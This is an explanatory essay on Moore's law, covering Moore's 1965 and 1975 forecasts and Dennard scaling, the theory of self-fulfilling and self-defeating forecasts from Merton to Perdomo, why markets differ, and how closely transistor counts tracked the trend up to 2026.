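# Moore's law as a trend that lasted while everyone knew of it, and what that means for technology forecasting

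## What Moore's law says, and why its fame raises a question

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published it in 1965 with an interval of one year, which he lengthened to about two years in 1975. He was projecting forward what the industry had done so far, and no physical principle requires the doubling. Chip makers nevertheless kept up roughly that pace for decades, and the observation became the best-known trend in technology. This surprised Moore, who said in *The Law That's Not a Law* (Courtland, 2015) that he had thought he "was just showing a local trend".

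A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries a whole electronic circuit. Before chips, workers wired separate components together by hand. The most important component is the transistor, an electrical switch whose two states represent the 0s and 1s of digital data, as Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations* explains. Moore's 1965 version of the law is based on the number of components, including parts such as resistors and diodes, while later versions are usually based on transistors alone. Manufacturers make chips in batches by printing the circuit patterns onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cutting it up. Some chips are defective, and the yield is the share that work.

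### The cost argument of 1965

In 1965 most chips went into expensive machines such as Minuteman missiles. Moore recalled in a September 1997 interview with Gibbs (*Gordon E. Moore*) that he had wanted to persuade readers that chips were also the route to cheap electronics. His article began as an internal Fairchild document, meant to encourage customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers (Laws 2015, *Moore's Law@50*). His argument is therefore about how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to pay the least for each.

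Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, described two opposing effects on the cost per component. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same whether they hold five components or ten, so for simple circuits the cost per component falls almost in proportion as the number rises. But defects are scattered at random over the wafer, and a more complex chip is more likely to be ruined by one. Yield drops, and past some point the wasted chips cost more than is saved by putting more components on each chip. The cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve as the number of components increases.

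A toy model (not Moore's own) reproduces the shape. In it, a chip costs C to make, and a fraction e^(−n/m) of chips with n components work, where m is larger for cleaner manufacturing processes. The cost per working component is then C × e^(n/m) / n, which is lowest at n = m. With m = 50, a component costs about 12% of C on a chip of 10 components, 5% on a chip of 50 and 27% on a chip of 200. If engineers improve the process enough to double m, the best number of components also doubles, and the lowest cost per component halves.

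Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on a chip with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. He plotted five of these lowest-cost numbers, going back to 1959, and the line joining them showed a doubling every year. He used a logarithmic axis, on which constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, and extended the line for ten years.

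The line passes through about 64 components in 1965. Ten yearly doublings multiply this by 1,024, giving 65,536, which Moore rounded to 65,000 for 1975. His figures do not fit together exactly. Ten doublings from the 50 in his text give only 51,200, and five doublings from 64 give 2,048 for 1970, twice what he wrote. This did not trouble him, because he only needed to claim that very complex chips would become the cheapest source of components. He told Gibbs that he "didn't really have any feeling for the precision of it".

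The forecast did not depend on smaller transistors either. Moore pointed out that manufacturers could already place components two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 per square inch. At that spacing, 65,000 components take up about a quarter of a square inch. The remaining task was to raise yields, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to that, only engineering work that somebody had to find worth paying for.

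### The revision of 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, examined where the growth had come from. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) covers the period from the first planar transistor of 1959 to a 16,384-bit memory chip of 1975, over which yearly doubling implies a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited this remainder to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that used more of the surface for working components and less for the isolation and wiring between them.

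This kind of cleverness stops yielding gains once the chip's surface is full. The 1975 memory chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which passes charge from one location to the next and needs no contacts inside the array, and it was already close to the tightest packing possible. Moore allowed at most another factor of four from cleverness, but he expected larger area and finer lines to keep contributing. Over 16 years, larger area had supplied 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6, for a total of about 16. Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain, or one every 1.7 years. Moore wrote that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year.

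Computer History Museum's *1965* instead connects this revision with the arrival of microprocessors, which pack their transistors less densely than memory chips do. In his paper, however, Moore derived the slowdown from the packing limit. Mollick (2006), a history of how the law took shape, found that this reasoning was partly wrong. CCD memories failed as products because natural background radiation disturbed them, so the slowdown came almost at once rather than around 1980, and Moore overestimated the number of components even though he had the new slope right.

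Mollick also noticed how much both forecasts relied on inside knowledge. The last point on the 1965 graph was a Fairchild product that had not yet reached the market, and in 1975 Moore knew which memory chips his industry had in development. Moore estimated that he was a year or two ahead of most people. This knowledge makes the forecasts a little less prophetic, at least for their first few years.

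### Eighteen months, and Dennard scaling

Many people know the law as a doubling every 18 months. According to Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, that figure came from David House, an Intel executive who worked out how the two-year doubling of transistors would affect computer performance. Moore denied ever having given it, saying, "House said 18 months, not me." The choice of interval makes a large difference over a decade.

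| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip, at the lowest cost per component | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| House | Computer performance | 18 months | About 100-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months | 32-fold |

Performance could grow faster than the number of transistors because the transistors were also getting faster. This was due to Dennard scaling, a rule formulated in 1974 by Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM. If every length in a transistor, and its operating voltage, shrinks by a factor k, the transistor takes up 1/k² of the area and can switch k times as often. The power it draws is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage times the switching frequency, so power changes by a factor of 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k². Power falls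 exactly as fast as area, so a square millimetre of chip gives off no more heat than before, although it holds k² times as many transistors, all running faster. With k = 1.4, density doubles and speed rises by 40%. Moore's 1965 article had already noted that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area. The rule broke down in the mid-2000s, when designers could no longer lower the voltage without letting too much current leak through transistors that were switched off. Clock speeds, the number of switching cycles per second, then largely stopped rising, while transistor counts continued to grow.

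### Four quantities with one name

Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of components per chip. People also use the name for transistor density, the cost of a transistor and the speed of computers. These often move together, so confusing them does little harm in conversation, but a test of whether the trend held can give different results depending on which one is measured.

Density is the number of transistors per unit of area, so the count per chip equals density times chip area, and a manufacturer can raise the count by making a bigger chip. By Moore's 1975 figures, the count had grown 65,000-fold but density only about 3,200-fold, and larger chips accounted for the difference. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) nevertheless describes transistor density as the number of transistors on a circuit. Density alone doesn't determine cost either. The cost of a working transistor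 equals the cost of processing a unit of wafer area, divided by density times yield. If a new factory doubles density but also doubles the cost of processing each square centimetre, transistors get no cheaper, and the reason Moore gave in 1965 for cramming more of them onto a chip no longer applies.

A chip's speed can change without any change in its number of transistors. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989. Improved models reached 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991. Speed doubled in two years, as the law is supposed to require, while the number of transistors per chip stayed the same.

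The names of manufacturing generations can also mislead. Manufacturers name each generation, or process node, by a length in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. TechSpot's *TSMC 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* reported, for example, that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC started volume production at its "2 nm" node in the fourth quarter of 2025. But since about the 22 and 28 nm generation, the number has not matched any measurable structure on the chip, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. If the names were real lengths, a step from 3 nm to 2 nm would multiply density by (3/2)², or 2.25. Because they are not, a steady succession of smaller node names is no evidence that density kept pace.

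### Why the fame is a puzzle

Forecasts of human behaviour can fail because the people concerned can read them and act differently. A pattern in share prices tends to disappear once traders know of it, because they buy ahead of the expected rise. A radio warning of heavy traffic on one road may empty that road. Moore's law was about the conduct of a fairly small number of companies, yet the trend continued after all of them came to know of it.

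The comparison with shares is not perfect. A trader profits from a pattern by acting before it, which makes the pattern disappear, but a chip maker who expects a denser chip next year has to build it to make any money, and building it extends the trend. This explains why knowing about the trend didn't have to end it, but not why that knowledge didn't speed it up or slow it down. Companies that know the schedule have every reason to beat it, and Moore told Gibbs that each of them did try to get ahead of the curve. If they had succeeded, the doubling time would have shrunk. They might equally have relaxed once they knew how long their rivals would need.

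Perhaps the knowledge made no difference, because physics, engineering and demand set the pace and chip makers would have kept to it even if Moore had written nothing. The computer scientist Calvin Lin leaned toward this view when he told Scientific American that if a faster rate had been possible, someone would have achieved it. The dates offer some support, since growth was fastest before 1975, when the law did not yet have the name that the Caltech professor Carver Mead gave it. When Moore later spoke to Mollick about the 1975 forecast, he said, "I don't think anyone was paying any attention to it." An investor's blog post, *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), traces a steady rise in computing power per dollar back to the 1890 census, and the early contributors to that rise could not have known of any curve. But computing power per dollar is a different quantity from components per chip,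 so the post shows at most that a smooth trend in computing can occur without people knowing about it.

Fame may also be a result of the trend's long life rather than a cause of it. Extrapolations that fail after five years rarely become famous. In the early 1960s, Moore himself forecast that wafers would be 57 inches across by the early 2000s, but Kanellos reported in 2003 that 12-inch wafers were only just reaching the market. If the law is famous because it happened to last, then the fact that it lasted while famous is less remarkable than it looks, and a forecaster should not expect the next well-publicised trend to do as well.

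The opposite view is that the knowledge sustained the trend, which would make the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because people act on it. Moore came to hold this view "in one respect". He told Gibbs that companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, "so they put the effort in to make it happen". The mechanism is plausible, since a chip maker needs new materials and machines from other firms to shrink its transistors, and those firms need to know when to have them ready. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his associates promoted the law among other companies for this reason, and set up industry roadmaps, shared timetables of technical targets, to fix the direction and pace. But this view does not explain the rate itself. Peter Denning, a computer scientist who thought the law might be self-fulfilling,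 told Scientific American that the constancy of the rate was a mystery. A shared target can keep companies in step, but it cannot make an unattainable rate attainable, and in 1975 Moore lowered the target to what he thought engineers could reach. If this view is right, the trend could last only as long as those companies were willing to keep paying for it.

The trend may instead have lasted because people changed what they counted. Mollick argues that Moore's law is really several laws that replaced one another under the same name. The measure moved from the cheapest chip to the most complex one, then to memory chips, and later included the transistor counts and speeds of processors. The early record also partly reflects selection. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because, as he explained in 1979, it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the possible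 limit. The omission was reasonable for his purpose, which was to show the frontier of production. But in 1977 his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in *Science* under a label that dropped the restriction to "complex" circuits, and readers saw what looked like nearly two decades of unbroken growth in chips generally. A forecaster who trusts such a record may correctly predict that something called Moore's law will continue but still be wrong about any particular quantity.

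Mollick thinks relabelling is only part of the explanation. In his account, it made the law look accurate for roughly its first 20 years, and competition from Japanese memory makers, from the late 1970s on, then held companies to a real pace of improvement. So more than one of the explanations can be true, for different decades or different quantities.

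## Theory: when publishing a forecast changes the outcome

The view that people kept Moore's law going by believing in it describes a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). He illustrated it with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and some depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails and the rumour comes true. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. In a footnote he also mentioned the "suicidal", or self-defeating, prophecy, which leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. Both kinds of prophecy are reflexive predictions, meaning forecasts whose publication changes the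 outcome.

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start. This suits a rumour about a sound bank, but it doesn't fit a growth rate well, because an industry has no true growth rate until its members decide how hard to work. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore also includes arbitrary beliefs, and asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Moore's law meets this condition if transistor counts would have doubled every three years had Moore said three years in 1975. If they would have doubled every two years anyway, he predicted the rate well but didn't influence it.

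Biggs's second condition is that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. The depositors think the bank was insolvent all along. British drivers know that they keep left only because everyone else does, so Biggs counts driving on the left as a convention. Chip makers seem closer to the drivers, since Moore said openly that companies put in the effort to stay on the curve. But the counterfactual matters more to a forecaster than whether the participants understand what is happening, so it does little harm to call both kinds of case self-fulfilling.

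The counterfactual is hard to test because, in hindsight, a belief that created its own evidence looks the same as one that was right from the beginning. Biggs reviews research on American banks in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set his parable, and reports that the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. So even a mechanism that seems obvious to everyone may explain only a small part of what happened.

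An experiment with songs, which Biggs also describes, shows that a false belief about popularity can partly make itself true. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts showed visitors to a website how often others had downloaded each song, then secretly reversed the ranking. The least popular songs gained downloads and the most popular lost them, but over time the very best songs climbed back up.

### Morgenstern's doubt

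Twenty years before Merton's article, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued that public forecasts of business conditions could not work. In his 1928 book, he claimed that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in *Fortune Tellers*, Friedman's 2014 history of early economic forecasters). Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to travel to the end of the line, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work this out too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on the train, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem got worse with more than two people.

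The economist Ludwig von Mises gave a business example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early. But Mises thought that reactions could also help a forecast come true. People who trust a prophecy of success may become lazy and miss the goal, or they may redouble their efforts. Morgenstern's argument holds only if the reaction spoils the forecast every time, and the argument does not show that it must.

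### The answer of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, showed that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it, provided the forecaster allows for the reaction in advance.

Suppose a forecaster announces the number p, and the outcome, once everyone has reacted, is R(p). R is called the response function, and a forecast is correct if R(p) = p. If the forecast and the outcome are both percentages between 0 and 100, then R(0) is at least 0 and R(100) is at most 100. The difference R(p) − p is therefore zero or positive when p = 0 and zero or negative when p = 100. If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the difference cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. There is therefore at least one forecast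 p* for which R(p*) = p*, and that forecast is correct. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to forecasts of several quantities at once.

Simon was interested in two reactions to polls. In the bandwagon effect, voters shift toward the leading party, and in the underdog effect they shift toward the trailing one, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues explain in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if no poll appeared, but loses half a point for every point a published poll puts her above 50%. If a pollster correctly estimates 55% and publishes it, she gets 52.5% and his forecast is wrong. If he publishes 53.3% instead, she loses about 1.7 points and gets 53.3%.

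Grunberg and Modigliani's own model was about the price of a commodity. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, and a published forecast influences that expectation. Because a correct public forecast can exist, the two economists concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is understanding the system, which forecasters who keep their forecasts private also have to do.

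The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but provides no way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find p* the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the election example, if voters react only half as strongly because they half-believe the poll, the correct forecast is 54%. A pollster who misjudges his credibility will publish the wrong figure even if he knows everything else.

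Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who choose a road to avoid traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. He finds that if a group contains many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible, because the announcement determines what people do. In that case the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge. Chip makers and their suppliers are trackers in at least one respect, since each wants to be ready when the others are.

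### Objections to the proof, and a later extension

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon's proof used a continuous function to describe votes, which are whole numbers. He also doubted that mathematics alone can establish a fact about society, even about what is possible. And he thought the proof was unnecessary, because published election forecasts had sometimes come true.

The point about whole numbers is correct but minor. If changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast will still be right to within one vote. The point matters even less for a growth rate, which can take any value. Aubert's doubt about mathematics is a stronger objection. The theorem applies to continuous functions that stay within a range, and we have to study an industry to find out whether it behaves like one. A slightly higher forecast may make a company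 switch from not building a new factory to building one, which would be a jump rather than a continuous response.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 investigation to a model of a whole economy of people trading under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction used only a very narrow class of data. This result applies only loosely to Moore's forecast, which was a single growth rate and far simpler than the predictions in the model. But it shows that Grunberg and Modigliani's reassuring conclusion depends on the setting.

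*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes a hypothetical event whose probability jumps as the forecast passes 50%. The probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. If the forecaster announces 50%, the probability is 51%, and if she announces 50.1%, it is 49.1%. But she can toss a coin to choose between these two forecasts. Her average forecast is then 50.05%, and the event also happens 50.05% of the time on average.

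Perdomo proved that a forecaster can learn to do something like this for any response function, with or without jumps, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range. She makes forecasts over many rounds and observes the outcome after each one. In one of his methods, she adds up her past errors for each number she might announce next, giving more weight to errors made at similar forecasts and in similar cases. She then announces a number for which the weighted errors add up to zero, or one end of the range if there is no such number. After n rounds she has n forecasting rules, and she picks one at random for each new case. With high probability her forecasts are then close to calibrated, which means that events she puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many rounds make the bound ten times smaller.

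This shows how to find a correct forecast without knowing the response function, a question the 1954 proofs left open. It would help a hospital that predicts heart disease for thousands of patients. But someone forecasting the pace of the chip industry has only one industry with one history, and cannot test hundreds of forecasts to see the effect of each.

Perdomo also warns that a calibrated forecast may be a bad one. In his example, the forecaster who hovers around 50% is calibrated on average, but her forecasts give no indication of whether the event will happen. Her mean squared error is about 0.25, the largest that any forecast in the example produces. If she announced 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time and her error would be 0.01. That forecast would be slightly miscalibrated, but publishing it would make the outcome more predictable. People who publish forecasts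 about society may want more from them than accuracy, since forecasts also affect what happens.

### A worked example with transistor density

As an invented example, suppose that transistor density would grow by 30% a year if nobody published a forecast, and that firms respond to a published forecast by moving growth halfway from 30% to the forecast rate. If the forecast is p% a year, the response function R(p) = 30 + (p − 30)/2 gives the actual growth rate in percent.

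Somebody now publishes a forecast of 41% a year, the pace of Moore's 1975 version. Firms close half of the 11-point gap, so density grows by 35.5% a year. Over ten years, density increases 21-fold, compared with 31-fold in the forecast and 14-fold if nobody had published one. The forecast was wrong, but it made chips about 50% denser than they would have been. An official who wanted denser chips might prefer it to an accurate forecast, which is the kind of steering Perdomo describes.

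The only correct forecast in this example is 30%, and a forecaster who learns from her errors will end up there. If she publishes 35.5% next, growth falls to 32.75%, and if she then publishes 32.75%, it falls to about 31.4%. Each revision halves the remaining gap, so her forecast approaches 30%, where it is accurate and has no effect on growth.

The same is true of any partial response. If firms close a fraction s of the gap, then R(p) = 30 + s(p − 30), which equals p only if p is 30 or s is exactly 1. But a forecast can be self-fulfilling in practice without being a fixed point. If firms close 90% of the gap, a forecast of 41% produces growth of 39.9%, and ordinary error in measuring chips would hide the difference.

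Suppose instead that firms can manage any pace from 25% to 45% a year and will adopt whichever one everybody expects. Every forecast in that range, including 30%, 41% and 44%, then fulfils itself. The table compares this complete matching with other ways firms might respond.

| How firms respond | Growth after a forecast of 41% | Forecasts that prove correct |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 30% | 30% |
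| They close half the gap | 35.5% | 30% |
| They relax, losing half a point for each point above 30% | 24.5% | 30% |
| They match it, anywhere from 25% to 45% | 41% | Any from 25% to 45% |
| They try to beat it by two points, up to a limit of 45% | 43% | 45% |

The last row is about the rivalry that Moore described. If every company moves faster than the forecast, any forecast below 45%, the fastest pace that engineering and money allow, proves too low. Forecasters who keep raising their numbers will arrive at that limit. In this case, publicity speeds up the industry for a while, but the limit determines its eventual pace.

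A forecast can set the pace of progress only where several paces are feasible and something makes firms settle on the same one. Firms have to coordinate because a chip maker cannot go faster than its suppliers. They need a way to learn what the others are planning, such as the industry roadmaps, and a reason to go along with it. If they have both, the forecast determines which of several stable paces they adopt, much as a country could have settled on driving on either side of the road.

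Comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot show which of these rows describes the real industry. We would expect growth of 41% after a forecast of 41% if firms matched any forecast, but also if they ignored forecasts and the forecaster had correctly judged that they would reach 41% on their own. Moore's two forecasts are poor evidence that forecasts changed the pace. Growth did slow down after he lowered the rate in 1975, but he lowered it because he saw that circuit cleverness was running out, which was itself a reason to expect slower growth. One would need to know how firms would have behaved under a forecast that was not based on the pace already expected.

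When people deliberately hold a trend steady, its steadiness is weak evidence about how long it can last. In the matching case, growth equals the forecast as long as the forecast is feasible, so the record looks equally smooth whether the limit is 42% or 80%. If the limit then falls to 35%, growth drops to 35% too, without any sign of this in the earlier figures.

### Why markets are different

Morgenstern's pessimism is much closer to the truth for asset prices. *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or ten elevenths. If coins behaved like markets, Yudkowsky writes, the odds would be back to about fifty-fifty, because everyone else had also seen the nine heads. His example is the Dow Jones share index, which once tended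 to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays. The pattern disappeared after people noticed and published it.

Yudkowsky explained in a postscript that the coin was a deliberate exaggeration, but it is based on a precise result, which Paul Samuelson published in 1965 as *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (Samuelson, reprinted 2015). He showed that, under fairly general assumptions, a price's next change is uncorrelated with its earlier changes. Suppose that today's price of a contract equals what traders, using everything they know, expect it to pay out at the end. Tomorrow they will know more, and the price will equal their new expectation. If they already expected to raise or lower their estimate tomorrow, they would do so now. The expected change in price is therefore zero, apart from a normal return for holding the contract.

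A contract pays $100 if a chip maker ships its next processor by December. Traders think this is 80% likely, so the contract costs $80. News from the factory next month has a two-thirds chance of being good, which would raise the price to $90, and a one-third chance of being bad, which would lower it to $60. The expected price next month is therefore $80, so nobody can expect to profit by buying today, even though the shipment itself is quite predictable.

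In reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter who signed as "behemoth" wrote that future events can be predictable even though future prices are not. For example, a contract paying $1 if a biased coin lands heads should cost about 91 cents, and the market price does not affect the coin. Another reader observed that a pattern disappears only if somebody can profit from it. A third asked about Moore's law, noting that it involves no opponent and plenty of positive feedback, but still thought it a fallacy to expect the rise to continue forever.

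People's responses to a forecast explain most of the difference between predicting share prices and predicting progress in chips. An investor who knows that transistor counts will double in two years cannot get rich by buying a chip maker's shares, because other investors know it too and the share price already reflects it. Their trading changes the share price but doesn't make transistors harder to shrink, so the doubling can still happen as expected. Investors who believe the forecast may even help it come true by funding the next factory.

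Even in markets, publication rarely destroys a pattern completely. The best-known measurement is McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), which examined 97 variables that academics had found to predict which shares would do better than others. Returns were 26% lower outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication. A trading rule that earned 1% a month in the original sample would have earned about 0.74% outside it and 0.42% after publication.

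The two declines have different explanations. Researchers who test many variables will find some that worked only by luck, and luck does not carry over to new data. McLean and Pontiff treat the fall of 26% as an upper limit on this effect, and attribute the further 32 percentage points to trading by investors who had learned of the research. McLean told Fortune (2012), when the paper was still a draft, that investors read the paper, start trading on the strategy, and push prices closer to fundamental values, which makes the strategy less profitable. Consistent with this, returns stayed higher for shares that are risky or hard to trade, where exploiting a pattern costs more.

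The 26% has a counterpart in technology, where people also pick out trends that have done unusually well. Such a trend may weaken after its discovery even if no company hears of it.

### Buyers who wait

Computer buyers are the one group that can gain from acting on Moore's law ahead of time, by waiting for a better machine. In a 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and other astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when waiting is worthwhile. The paper is partly a joke (according to a footnote, it took two days to write), but the mathematics is sound.

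They assume that the computing power available for a fixed price doubles every 18 months. A researcher has a calculation that would take N months on the best machine she can afford today. If she first waits s months, she can buy a machine that is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the calculation takes N × 2^(−s/18) months. Counting from today, she finishes after

T(s) = s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and takes something off the second. At the start, waiting one month shortens the calculation by about N × (ln 2)/18 months, where ln 2 is roughly 0.69. This is more than one month only if N is greater than 18/ln 2, or about 26. Researchers with shorter calculations should begin at once. For longer ones, the best waiting time is the point where one more month of delay saves exactly one month of computing:

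s* = 26 × ln(N/26).

If the researcher starts at the best time, the calculation will take 26 months on the new machine, however large it is. A calculation that would take 41.2 months today is best started after a year, and she will finish it 3.25 months earlier than if she started today. For one that would take ten years, she should wait about 40 months, and she will finish five and a half years from today.

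Some scientists took the rule seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which is about using computers to study the interiors of stars, cites it when discussing which machine to build next. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument with the same constant, expressed as 2.17 years, and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the faster machines never arrive, a researcher who waited for them has lost that time. The rule also depends on the doubling time. If performance doubles every 24 months, only calculations longer than about 35 months are worth delaying.

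Gottbrath and colleagues considered a single buyer whose decision has no effect on the industry. If many buyers waited to buy, chip makers would earn less in the meantime and might have less to spend on the next generation. A published forecast of rapid progress would then slow progress, and Moore's law would be partly self-defeating.

This effect is probably small. Most people buy a computer for work that takes minutes or hours, and the calculation gives them no reason to wait. Buyers with very long computations postpone their spending but do not cancel it. Suppose they account for a tenth of all sales, each delays by a year, and the market grows by 10% a year. After a gap in the first year, their purchases run a year behind and are about 9% lower than they would have been, which reduces total sales by about 1%. Total sales then grow at the same rate as before. Expected progress also gives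 owners a reason to replace working machines sooner, which raises sales.

A forecast of faster progress does not necessarily make each buyer wait longer, either. For a calculation that would take 60 months on today's machine, the best delay is 19 months if speed doubles every 24 months, and about 22 months if it doubles every 18 or every 12. A faster pace makes waiting worthwhile for more people, but it also brings the better machine sooner. And if waiting did slow the industry noticeably, buyers would expect less from next year's machines, and fewer would wait.

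## Measurements: how closely the trend held from 1965 to 2026

How closely Moore's law held depends heavily on what one counts. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that number every two years gives about 309 billion by 2025. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, released the B300 that year with 208 billion transistors, two-thirds of the predicted number. That is a small miss after 54 years and a 90-million-fold increase, equivalent to doubling every 2.04 years instead of every 2. But the B300 is made of two joined pieces of silicon, while the 4004 was a single piece.

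### Transistors per chip

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. For most of the law's history a chip had only one die, so the transistor count per chip was the same as the count per die. The table compares Nvidia's transistor counts for its largest graphics processing units (GPUs) with the line that starts at the 4004 and doubles every two years. GPUs do many calculations in parallel and handle most AI work.

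| Year | GPU | Billions of transistors per die | Billions in the whole GPU | Two-year line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | V100 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| 2020 | A100 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 54.6 |
| 2022 | H100 | 80 | 80 | 109 |
| 2024 | B200 | 104 | 208 | 218 |
| 2026 | Rubin | up to 168 | 336 | 437 |

The transistor count of a single die followed the trend line until 2020 and then fell behind. From 2020 to 2024, the count for Nvidia's largest die grew at a rate that would double it in about four years. Nvidia brought the whole GPU back to within 5% of the line in 2024 by joining two dies, but adding a second die doubles the count only once. By 2026 Rubin was 23% below the line, and Nvidia would need four dies to double the count again this way.

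The change came partly because the machines that print circuits onto a wafer can expose only a limited area at a time, and GPU dies had grown almost to that size. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) add in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that smaller dies usually have higher yields. Some Nvidia products of the 2010s also carried more than one GPU die, but a fairly slow switch on the circuit board connected them. The newer pairs of dies have a dedicated high-speed link, and Del Sozzo and colleagues count each pair as one GPU.

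AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, also reached the line by combining dies. Its MI300X of 2023 has 153 billion transistors across a dozen dies, against 154 billion on the line. AMD's 2025 model has 185 billion, or 60% of the line's value for that year. The WSE-3, introduced by Cerebras in 2024, has 4 trillion transistors on one piece of silicon, 18 times the predicted number. But that piece takes up most of a wafer and has fewer transistors per square millimetre than Nvidia's H100.

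The evidence of a slowdown is clearer for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most software. In *What's next for computing?* (October 2026), the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey wrote that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". He plotted the average number of transistors on each year's CPUs from 1975 to 2025, and the counts have fallen below the line that doubles every two years. Koomey and Zachary Schmidt had begun collecting the data about five years earlier, with money from a client at Sony PlayStation, and later merged their work with that of Neil Thompson's group at MIT. MIT released the combined MIT processor database, which covers both CPUs and GPUs, on 17 November 2026 (Koomey, *MIT processor database just released*, 2026).

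An average over all of a year's CPUs, unlike the figure for the largest chip, can fall behind merely because manufacturers release more small, cheap models. But it is harder to inflate by picking one impressive product, which the law's supporters have often done.

*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), a less careful source than Koomey, also puts recent processors below the line for doubling every two years, though its headline is that the law still holds. The page, from the automated statistics site The Stochastic Parrot, fits a trend to Wikipedia's list of microprocessors and finds a doubling every 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026. Over 55 years, that slower rate leaves a chip with about a third of the transistors predicted by doubling every two years.

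The site splits the list into an earlier and a later half, and the doubling time lengthens from 2.08 to 2.44 years. The difference could be chance (p = 0.16), but the test could easily miss a real slowdown because the later half is so scattered. The year of release explains only 35% of the variation in transistor counts there, compared with 88% in the earlier half.

The data scatter partly because "processor" can now mean one die or a package of many, so the same product family can be used to argue that Moore's law is alive or that it is dead. In AMD's Zen 5 family of 2024, a die with eight processor cores has 8.3 billion transistors, about 4% of what the two-year line predicts. A server processor with sixteen of these dies has 133 billion, or 61% of the prediction, not counting the extra die that handles input and output.

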